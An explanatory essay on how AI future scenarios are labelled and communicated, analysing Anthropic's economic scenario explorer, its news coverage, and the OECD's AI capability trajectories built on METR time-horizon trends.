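# Communicating AI futures with scenario bands, and the risk of outcomes that no model produced

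## What a scenario band is and where its contents come from

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, given stated assumptions. Energy companies, armed forces and climate researchers have planned with scenarios for decades, and in the past few years governments, research institutes and AI companies have published many about artificial intelligence. Authors who want to cover a wide range of futures in a few pages usually sort them into a handful of classes, or scenario bands. Each band has a short label, such as "slow" or "rapid", and a description of the world that the label stands for. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for policymakers, has five bands, labelled from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

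A band's description can mix statements that differ greatly in how well they are supported. One sentence may give a growth rate from an equation, the next a percentage from a survey, and a third a remark about public anger that the author added because it fitted the scenario. These statements look the same in print, and readers who cannot tell them apart may over-trust the description, giving it more weight than the evidence supports. Experiments on detailed stories about the future suggest that many readers do this.

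Decision-makers use scenarios because some questions have no probabilities that everyone accepts. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, describes situations in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. If a finance ministry plans around one best estimate of AI's effect on tax revenue, the plan is only as good as the estimate. The ministry can instead test the plan against several futures to find where it fails. Heavy reliance on income tax, for example, may do no harm if AI progress is slow but a great deal of harm if wages shrink. A scenario used this way need not be likely, but it must be possible and different enough from the others to test another part of the plan. The UK Government Office for Science wrote its five futures for this use. It gave no likelihoods, and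 it assumed no intervention by the UK government so that officials could try out their own policies.

### Why "plausible" gives no probability

People who write scenarios nearly always call them plausible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has had to define the word carefully because its reports combine stories about society with the output of climate models. IPCC (2007) treated plausibility as a subjective judgement of whether a future is possible at all, and assumed that an implausible future has zero or negligible likelihood. It also defined scenarios as plausible pictures of the future "without ascribed likelihoods".

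Calling a scenario "plausible" means only that its probability is above some minimum, so the label covers a future with a 3% chance as well as one with a 60% chance. Five plausible scenarios need not have a 20% chance each, and the middle one need not be the most likely. Their chances may not add up to 100% either, because scenarios can overlap. The Government Office for Science, for example, expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios.

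Plausibility also depends on how well the parts of a story fit together, so a more plausible story can be less probable. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance and thinks mass unemployment would follow in one such case out of five. The chance of both is 0.14 × 0.2, or 2.8%. The story that includes unemployment may be more convincing because it supplies a consequence, but adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable.

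Specialists have not agreed on what "plausibility" means or how to apply the term, as Urueña found in *Understanding "plausibility"*. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". Ordinary readers may not distinguish plausibility from likelihood. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked some people for "plausible" high and low values and others for "probable" ones, and the two groups gave broadly similar answers.

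### Forecasts and conditional forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, sometimes with a probability or a range. A conditional forecast is a statement of what they expect if something else happens. Scenario bands encourage conditional forecasts, which readers can easily mistake for unconditional ones.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. They described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" bands of AI capability for 2030. In "slow", AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In "rapid", it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave "slow" an average probability of 38.6%, "moderate" 47.4% and "rapid"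 14.0%. They also forecast yearly growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) for 2025–2029, once for each band and once with no assumption about AI. Their median forecasts were 2.0% for "slow", 2.6% for "moderate" and 3.3% for "rapid".

The forecast with no assumption should be close to the three conditional forecasts, each weighted by the probability of its band:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

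The economists' actual median was 2.5%. (The rule holds exactly for averages and only roughly for medians.) A newspaper that reported "economists expect AI to lift growth to 3.3%" would be wrong, even though the number comes from the survey, because 3.3% applies only to a scenario that the economists gave about a one-in-seven chance.

### Three sources of a statement

A calculated outcome is a result that a stated model computes from stated inputs. Climate researchers call it a projection. IPCC (2018) distinguishes projections from predictions because a projection depends on assumptions, such as those about technology or the economy, that may or may not come true.

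An elicited outcome is a forecast that researchers obtain by asking people a defined question. The growth figures above are examples. Respondents saw historical data and the rules for later determining the true answer. For GDP in the "rapid" band, they gave low, central and high estimates.

A written outcome is a detail that a scenario's writers composed, which evidence may inform but which no model computed and no panel forecast. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published an unusually full account of how its staff arrived at the futures in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. They listed 25 factors, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and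 grouped the rest into about ten types. Job loss, defined as a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points because of AI, was among the 25 factors but not the final nine, because the team saw it as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become. A sentence about unemployment in a story built this way therefore rests on the writers' inference from the answers to other questions.

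That is legitimate, and none of the three sources is always better than the others. An equation can be worse than a careful paragraph, and a panel can share a mistake. The sources differ in how a sceptical reader can check them. The reader can rerun a model with other inputs, or look up a survey question and see how widely the answers varied. For a written detail, the reader can only examine the argument, if there is one.

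Readers can be misled when the source of an outcome is hidden. An unmodelled outcome is a written outcome that a reader could mistake for a calculated or elicited one. A sentence that is harmless in a short story can become an unmodelled outcome when it appears beside a chart.

### An invented tool with one input

A hypothetical website has one slider, which sets the yearly growth of an index of AI capability, and one result, the size of GDP in ten years if GDP today is 100. The site calculates yearly GDP growth as 2% plus one twentieth of yearly capability growth, then compounds that rate over ten years. Its builder fitted this formula to data in which capability grew by between 0% and 100% a year. The site labels results below 130 "slow", results from 130 to 150 "moderate" and results above 150 "rapid".

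| Capability growth per year | GDP growth per year | GDP after ten years | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 128 | slow |
| 30% | 3.5% | 141 | moderate |
| 45% | 4.25% | 152 | rapid |
| 100% | 7% | 197 | rapid |
| 300% | 17% | 481 | rapid |

The builder has added a description under "rapid" in which output grows by more than half within a decade and mass unemployment spreads as machines take over office work. This small tool has four faults, and fixing one would not fix the others.

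The arithmetic has no term for workers, wages or jobs, so the mass unemployment in the label is a detail the writer added. A GDP of 152 is compatible with an unemployment rate of 4% or of 25%. Yet a user who moves the slider from 30% to 45% sees mass unemployment appear when the label changes, as if the extra capability had produced it. The detail is also a risky guess. Karger and colleagues asked economists about unemployment, and the median forecast for 2030 was 6% under "rapid", against 5% with no assumption about AI. The same economists still expected a substantial loss of work in that band. Their median forecast has the share of adults who work or look for work falling from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, and the researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. People who have stopped looking for a job do not count as unemployed, so on this panel's forecasts "mass unemployment"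 would be the wrong phrase even for a future with millions fewer people in work.

The bands are also not exhaustive, meaning that some possible futures fall outside all of them. The three labels cover every number the tool can produce, but the tool can't produce every possible future. Its lowest setting, zero capability growth, already gives a GDP of 122, so no setting leads to a future in which AI improves quickly while a war or a banking crisis holds GDP at 105. Real sets have gaps for more deliberate reasons. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse mattered more for policy and the team wanted a manageable number. A reader who thought the published set was complete would conclude that free release always ends in misuse. Karger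 and colleagues avoided gaps by asking respondents which of the three bands would best match the state of AI in 2030, so every future is assigned to a band, even if it resembles none of them very closely.

A single label can also cover a wide range of outcomes. At 152 the economy has grown by half, at 197 it has nearly doubled, and both are "rapid". Risk matrices, the tables in which safety staff combine a rating for likelihood with a rating for severity, have the same problem. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls it range compression when quantitatively very different risks receive the same rating. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the risk inside a single cell of the table can vary by a factor of 100 if each step on both scales stands for a tenfold difference.

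The economists' forecasts show that even a carefully defined label can cover very different outcomes. Under "rapid", their typical low and high estimates for yearly growth in 2045–2049 were 1.0% and 7.0%. An economy doubles in about 70 years at the lower rate and in about ten at the higher. For growth up to 2030, Karger and colleagues merged "slow" and "moderate" into one band and found that 94.9% of the total variance in the forecasts lay within bands rather than between them. Learning today which of the two bands would come true would therefore remove, on average, only about a twentieth of the variance in these forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the spread may come from the label itself, because one respondent may picture AI just past the threshold for "rapid" and another may picture it far beyond.

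The last row of the table has a different defect. With the slider at 300%, the tool returns a GDP of 481. The arithmetic is correct, but the builder's data stopped at 100%, and nothing shows that the straight line continues to three times that value. Growth might level off because power stations take years to build, or it might accelerate. Narrower bands would not help, since the number has no support. This defect is also harder to notice than the remark about unemployment, because the tool did calculate the number and the site prints it in the same type as the others. *Definitions and concepts*, a chapter in a draft of the UK government's guide to sound analysis, says analysts should record whether their work depends on specific conditions to remain valid. For this tool, the condition would be capability growth between 0% and 100% a year.

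## Anthropic's economic scenario explorer: three calculated paths and what the model omits

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a website, *What will our economic future look like?*, where users enter their expectations about AI and see what these would mean for the US economy in 2030. The site runs on a model that five economists set out in a companion paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They publish the equations and inputs, and use them to compute three scenarios labelled "modest", "substantial" and "extreme". A sceptic can therefore recompute their figures for GDP, wages and unemployment. The economists write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them".

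### Tasks, workers and machines

The model treats the economy as a huge number of small pieces of work. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an instance is one performance of it. Either a worker or capital (machines, computers and software) performs each instance, whichever costs less. Total output Y combines the output y of every instance in a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

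Y = ( Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight ωᵢ is the instance's share of spending before AI. The elasticity σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which simplifies the formula to Y = 1 / Σ(ωᵢ²/yᵢ).

At this value, a shortage of one task limits how much the others can add to total output. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 50, for a total of 100. If machines multiply the output of one task by ten, the total rises only to 182, and it can never pass 200 while the other task stays at 50. Published estimates of σ range from below one to above one, so 0.5 is a choice, and people who expect AI to cause explosive growth would consider it cautious.

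The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4% of workers, and AI can do tasks only in these occupations. AI affects the other group, which includes electricians and cleaners, through wages and job openings. Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2% a year.

### The seven numbers behind each label

Five inputs describe AI and two describe how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The table gives their values for 2030.

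| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used, in logs (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value of a job search outside one's own group (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
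| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month (θ) | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. The economists estimate m at 14% from data on how people use Claude at work, and set d at 10% based on US Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions, some better supported than others. The modest scenario assumes one new task for every two automated ones, which matches an estimate for 1987–2017. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which has no such precedent.

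### From inputs to GDP in the "substantial" scenario

A reader can calculate the substantial scenario by hand with the paper's simplified equations. In this scenario, AI performs 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the work in 2030, and a log productivity gain of 0.45 makes that work about 57% more productive. Multiplying 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 gives mda = 0.054, the average saving across all the work that people did before AI.

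Automation also increases demand for capital, which raises its price. Δln is the log difference from the no-AI path, and r is the rental price of capital. s_L and s_K are the shares of income that go to labour and capital before AI, 0.6 and 0.4. The elasticity ε is 3, so the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price.

Δln r ≈ [mda + ((1−ρ) − (1−σ)a) × ψmd/s_K] / (ε + σ/s_L)
= [0.054 + 0.525 × 0.225] / 3.83 ≈ 0.045

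Output per worker then follows:

Δln(Y/L) ≈ mda + (1−ρ)ψmd − (1−σ)ψmda − σ(s_K/s_L)Δln r
= 0.054 + 0.0675 − 0.020 − 0.015 ≈ 0.086

The saving adds 0.054. Shifting 9% of the work to machines, minus the new tasks for people, adds 0.0675. The remaining human work becomes a bottleneck, which subtracts 0.020, and more expensive capital subtracts another 0.015.

A log gap of 0.086 is about 9.0%. The paper's exact equations give about 8.9% for an economy in which displaced workers could start new jobs immediately. The published figure is lower, at 8.3%, because changing jobs takes time. Without AI, GDP would rise from 100 in 2024 to 112.7 at the start of 2030, so in the substantial scenario it would reach 112.7 × 1.083, or about 122.

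Higher productivity accounts for only about 3 of those 8 percentage points. Most of the rest comes from a capital stock 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, so the result depends heavily on how fast the economy can add capital.

### How job losses become unemployment

Unlike the invented one-slider tool, this model calculates unemployment month by month. AI reduces the number of workers needed in cognitive occupations, and growth in output increases the number needed in other occupations. If wages adjusted instantly and people could switch occupations overnight, this shift would not keep anyone out of work for longer than usual.

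In the model, wages for cognitive work fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. After a year, they have closed half the gap to the wage at which employers would keep all their staff. Employers first stop replacing people who quit, and if that is not enough, they lay others off.

People laid off from shrinking occupations search in both groups, but a search outside their own group counts for only a fraction, μ, of a search inside it, because a software engineer can't become an electrician in a month. The normal value of μ, 0.17, is based on how often Americans who found jobs in 2010–2019 changed groups. Korinek and colleagues chose lower values for the two stronger scenarios, partly because managers and professionals change groups less often than sales and office staff, and partly because changing is presumably harder when many people try at once. Growing occupations advertise each month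 for only part of the staff they lack. A matching formula calculates hires from the number of searchers and openings, and searchers who aren't hired remain unemployed.

In the model, everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another, but the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected many people to leave the labour force. The official unemployment rate in a future like the extreme scenario could therefore be well below the model's figure.

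### What the three scenarios look like in 2030

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
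| Other wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. They receive 45% of GDP instead of about 60%, but the economy is 32% larger, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Owners of capital receive the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers, and point out that no country has ever made transfers that large in response to a new technology.

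The results are less precise than their decimals suggest. The economists reran the model with different values of ε, which sets how strongly capital responds. They say ε is not measured and does not distinguish the scenarios. With ε at 1, the extreme scenario's GDP is 21.3% above the no-AI path and the average wage is 9.2% below it. With an unlimited supply of capital, both are above that path, GDP by 43.3% and the average wage by 30.1%. A reader who knows only the label "extreme" therefore cannot tell whether the average worker gains or loses.

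Unemployment depends just as much on how quickly wages adjust, and the economists say researchers have not agreed on that speed. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages were fully flexible, they would fall 42.2% below the no-AI path, and overall unemployment would be 3.1%, lower than without AI. If wages were very rigid, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn 2.8% more than without AI, and overall unemployment would reach 15.2%. The AI is the same in both cases, so whether the scenario shows mass unemployment or a collapse in office pay depends on an assumption about how employers adjust wages.

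### What 10,980 Americans expected

Between 11 and 23 August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults five questions about AI. It asked when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how much people would use AI for the work it can do, whether AI would work alone, how much time it saves, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

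Korinek and colleagues turned the answers into inputs for the model. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which gives m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44. The factor 0.95 allows for work that people will still do in person, and 0.62 is the cognitive share of all work. The resulting value lies between those of the substantial and extreme scenarios, while the median answer on automation, 0.47, is slightly below the modest scenario's value. The economists then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3% to 19%.

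The survey respondents gave their views on AI but did not forecast GDP or unemployment, which the model calculated from those views. Part of the match with the "substantial" scenario is also built in, because the economists took the inputs the survey didn't cover, such as the creation of new tasks, from that scenario.

The result also depends on how the capability question is worded. When the survey asked cognitive workers what share of their own working hours AI could handle by 2030, the median answer was 27%, compared with the 71% implied by the list of eight tasks. Using 27% would put m at about 0.17, below its value in even the modest scenario.

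### What the model leaves out

For anyone worried about jobs, the model's largest omission is demand. When people lose their jobs, they spend less, so businesses sell less and may lay off more people. The model has no such loop because its output depends on what the economy can produce, not on whether customers can afford it. The Citrini memo of February 2026, a fictional account of an AI crisis, centers on this loop. The model also excludes ordinary business cycles and disruption in financial markets, so it can't show a recession that begins with a collapse in AI investment. It leaves out government responses too, which could soften the losses or slow the technology.

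The model also omits catastrophe, which some Anthropic staff consider a serious possibility. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* noted that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had just put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That decade extends well past 2030, but the scenarios clearly don't cover every possible outcome.

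The model also omits robots. In its extreme scenario, workers outside the cognitive occupations earn a third more than they would without AI, because demand for their work rises and machines cannot do it. Better robots would put that gain in doubt. Korinek and colleagues stop the model at 2030 largely because they expect the assumption that machines cannot do this work to become less safe after that.

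The model's assumptions about research hold growth down. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a larger economy spends more on it. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth of the stock of ideas from 1.67% to only 2.02% a year, and by 2030 the stock is just 0.6% larger than without AI. New ideas do not improve AI or automate further tasks. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors (recursive self-improvement), the model can include the effect only through the value someone picks for a. It therefore cannot produce the explosive growth that Korinek and Jones have studied in other papers, and the authors call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound".

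These omissions do not cancel out, because weak demand would raise unemployment above the model's figures, while robots or faster research could raise growth above them.

### What "extreme" means

The labels reflect how the scenarios compare with earlier studies. "Modest" is slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and "substantial" is close to forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023. "Extreme" is well above both and comparable to research on how human-level AI could affect growth. Although it is extreme by the standards of mainstream economics, larger effects are possible, because under its inputs AI can't do a fifth of cognitive work and does only 60% of the rest.

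The economists give no probabilities, so the label "extreme" does not mean "very unlikely" either. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The extreme scenario's 11.9% is near the bottom of that range.

Anthropic reports that some of the outside economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, has since argued publicly against forecasts of double-digit growth. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Moll thinks such growth would require automation to spread faster than it ever has, demand to absorb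 all the new output, and AI to start improving itself, all at the same time. The model assumes the fast spread and the demand, and whoever sets the inputs decides whether AI improves itself, so the model's 15% growth rate is not evidence against Moll.

### How the explorer presents the scenarios

On its website, Anthropic likens the modest scenario to the internet, places the substantial one above the internet or the railroad, and calls the extreme one unprecedented. The model does not calculate how much the internet or the railroad added to GDP, so the first two comparisons are written outcomes rather than calculated ones. The statement that the extreme scenario would likely require recursively self-improving AI is also a written outcome, a judgement about what could produce the scenario's inputs. The inputs alone do not establish it, since the extreme scenario's productivity gain of 0.80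 is only half of the 1.6 that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude in 2025.

Some descriptions on the site are stronger than the model's results support. Anthropic says that in the extreme scenario, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and "does nearly all of them autonomously". In the model, however, AI does 30% of all work, which is 48% of cognitive work, and people do the rest. The 90% in the inputs is the share of AI's own work that it does without a person.

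The growth figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic describes the economy in the substantial scenario as growing at twice its normal rate, which fits that scenario's average of a little over 4% a year from mid-2026 to 2030. For the extreme scenario, the site gives the rate in the final twelve months, 15% a year, rather than the average of about 10%. The site adds that the economy would double every 4.5 years at the 15% rate. The economy doesn't double in any scenario, since the model ends in 2030, when the economy in the extreme scenario is about 40% larger than in mid-2026.

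Users answer questions on five subjects: what AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does alone, how much it raises productivity and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The model then computes GDP, wages, unemployment and labour's share of income, and users can compare their answers with the survey respondents' answers. With no adoption of AI, the economy continues as usual. The results can also go far beyond those labelled "extreme". Gizmodo found that the tool's upper limits produce an economy 50% larger than today's, with unemployment of nearly 30%.

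The site introduces the results with "You predicted one possible future for the economy," but the user did not predict that future. Someone can expect AI to do most office work by 2030 and still disagree with the model about wages or capital, which are not among the five subjects. The wording also fits poorly with the paper, which stresses that its own scenarios are not predictions.

The site opens with the caveat that nobody yet knows how AI will reshape the economy, and it notes after the main findings that the model omits robots. The fuller list of omissions comes at the very end, in a section that also thanks the reviewers and gives an unusually frank account of their unresolved criticisms. The paper's introduction states that the scenarios have no probabilities, but the site's main text does not repeat this. A visitor who leaves after the charts will have seen GDP figures of $34.1 trillion,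 $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion without learning that the model has no recessions.

### Which caveats reached the news

Journalists working from the paper and the website kept different caveats. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the …*, an NPR report, said that the economists do not predict which outcome is more likely, but left out the list of the model's omissions. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* listed most of the omissions and warned that the scenarios do not cover every possible future, but did not mention likelihood. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* was among the most complete of these reports, although its headline also said "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind" without mentioning a scenario.

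| Report | Likelihood of the scenarios | Omissions mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nolan, in Fortune | Anthropic does not say which is likelier | Demand, business cycles, financial disruption, policy, catastrophe |
| Michigan Public | The economists do not say which is likelier | None |
| Tom's Guide | The scenarios are not predictions | Demand, business cycles, financial disruption, policy, catastrophe, robots |
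| Axios | Not mentioned | Demand, recessions, financial turmoil, political obstacles, catastrophe, robots |
| Gizmodo | Not mentioned; "predict" in the headline | Catastrophe, a collapse of the AI boom |

None of the five mentioned that the model omits feedback from research, which is the authors' main reason for calling part of their result a lower bound. Nolan repeated the website's stronger wording, writing that AI in the extreme scenario does almost all knowledge work autonomously, about twice as much as it does in the model. Michigan Public reported that the average survey respondent "projects" a significant boost in economic growth, but the growth projection came from the model.

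Conditions disappeared most easily from headlines and summaries. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) based its headline only on the extreme scenario, though the summary below explained that there were three. The News International's *Anthropic's new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026) presented the scenarios as a prediction. The summary of Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* combined a "supercharged" GDP with flat wages for knowledge workers, but those wages are flat in the substantial scenario and fall by more than a tenth in the extreme one.

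Two articles on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn misreport the numbers. 鲍's *Anthropic又发文：AI时代的经济会是什么样子？* correctly describes the substantial scenario in the body as a doubling of the growth rate, but its summary says GDP itself doubles. In the model, GDP is 8.3% above the no-AI path. 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* covers a Harvard talk by Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, and a subheading says labour's share of income may plunge by 15%. The subheading omits the word "extreme" and misstates the fall, which is 15 percentage points, from 60% to 45%, or a quarter of the share.

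A headline can include the scenario that a figure depends on. EconoTimes used the most dramatic of the three figures in its headline, *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario*, but still named the scenario.

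## The OECD's four AI trajectories: trend lines under everyday words

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, advises governments on economic policy. In February 2026, six of its staff published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), which sets out four classes of scenario for AI in 2030. They describe what AI systems might be able to do and do not cover GDP or wages. Anthropic's scenarios came from one set of equations, whereas each of the OECD's classes combines three parts with different origins: a trend line, nine scores and a long description.

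In "progress stalls", the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and need detailed prompts and checking. In "progress slows", they are useful assistants for tasks that would take a person hours or days. In "progress continues", they carry out many month-long professional projects on a computer with little supervision. In "progress accelerates", they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, although robots still mostly lag behind. Each trajectory has a historical parallel, from passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off around 1960, to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell ever faster. Technologies have followed all four paths before, but these parallels are not evidence about which one AI will take.

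### How METR measures the length of a task

The trend line comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so that it knows how long most of the tasks take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

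The number measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to a project, who need longer than an experienced employee would.

METR found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues extend this trend from GPT-5's 137 minutes under four different assumptions. (Their text also gives GPT-5 a horizon of 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17.)

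| Scenario | Assumption | Doublings by mid-2030 | Human working time | Length given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | Every doubling takes 7 months | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 15.3 | 90,000 hours | More than 1 month |

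The annex gives no start date, but it can be inferred from the published results. Growing from 137 minutes to 24 days takes eight doublings, or 56 months, and 56 months before mid-2030 is about October 2025, when evidence collection ended. The third and fourth columns of the table use that period.

The labels sound milder than the growth they describe. Under "stalls", the tasks that AI can do still double in length once more. Under "slows", they become about 25 times as long, though the word suggests that little changes. Under "continues", they become 256 times as long.

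The paper counts a day as 24 working hours. Its one-month limit is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take someone working 40 hours a week more than four months. The "24 days" of software work under "continues" is 585 hours, or nearly 15 weeks for that person. But AI would fail half the time on tasks of that length, while the description of the same scenario has AI completing month-long tasks "with high reliability". According to an endnote, horizons at an 80% success rate would be five to ten times shorter, which reduces the 585 hours to between one and a half and three weeks of full-time work. The month in the description is longer than that, but shorter than the nearly 15 weeks at a 50% success rate.

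### Ten per cent less time for each doubling

Under "accelerates", the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6.3 and the third 5.67. The time needed for n doublings is

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 70 months without passing it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 70 months. Starting from October 2025, the formula gives tasks of infinite length in August 2031. Steady growth produces ten doublings in the same time.

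By mid-2030, 56 of the 70 months have passed. Setting 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) equal to 56 gives 0.9ⁿ = 0.2, so n is about 15.3 doublings, compared with 8 under "continues". The first eight doublings take 40 months, and the other seven or so take the remaining 16. By then, a new doubling takes about six weeks, and the horizon is roughly 45 years of full-time work for one person, some 155 times as long as under steady growth.

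The published figures show none of this, because Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month. They assume that time horizons beyond that length are no longer a useful measure of capability, which is a sensible reason for a limit. But the limit also makes the two scenarios look alike. One is listed as "24 days" and the other as "more than 1 month", and even steady growth would pass one month about two months after the mid-2030 snapshot.

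The paper applies the same assumptions to six other kinds of task. For four of them the formula has no answer for 2030, a bigger problem that the paper hides by reporting "more than 1 month" for each. It puts the doubling time for hard science questions at 2.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many fit into 25 months. For mathematics, computer use and web navigation, the same happens within 29, 40 and 50 months. Autonomous driving has a doubling time of 20 months and barely speeds up, because the doubling time shrinks with each doubling rather than each year. Its result is "1 day" under both "continues" and "accelerates".

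Readers can't tell from the word "accelerates" how much acceleration the authors assumed, or why. The authors state the 10% in the scenario's description but wait until the annex to call it "relatively arbitrary" and show how much the scenario's timing depends on it. They write that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, could arrive in 2034 at 3%, and could arrive by 2037 with no acceleration. They don't say what task length would mark its arrival. It can't be one month, since steady growth would reach that length in 2030.

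The past data do not settle the matter. METR fitted several curves to its results for models released up to March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. That counts against assuming acceleration, but the estimated speed of steady doubling depends on the years in the sample. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which appeared days before the OECD paper, uses a larger set of tasks. It again finds a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but only 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over 56 months, doubling every 131 days would produce 13 doublings. Doubling every 89 days would produce 19, which is more than the 15.3 of "accelerates". Someone who expects no acceleration could therefore expect more progress than the most extreme of the four classes contains.

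METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take them eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

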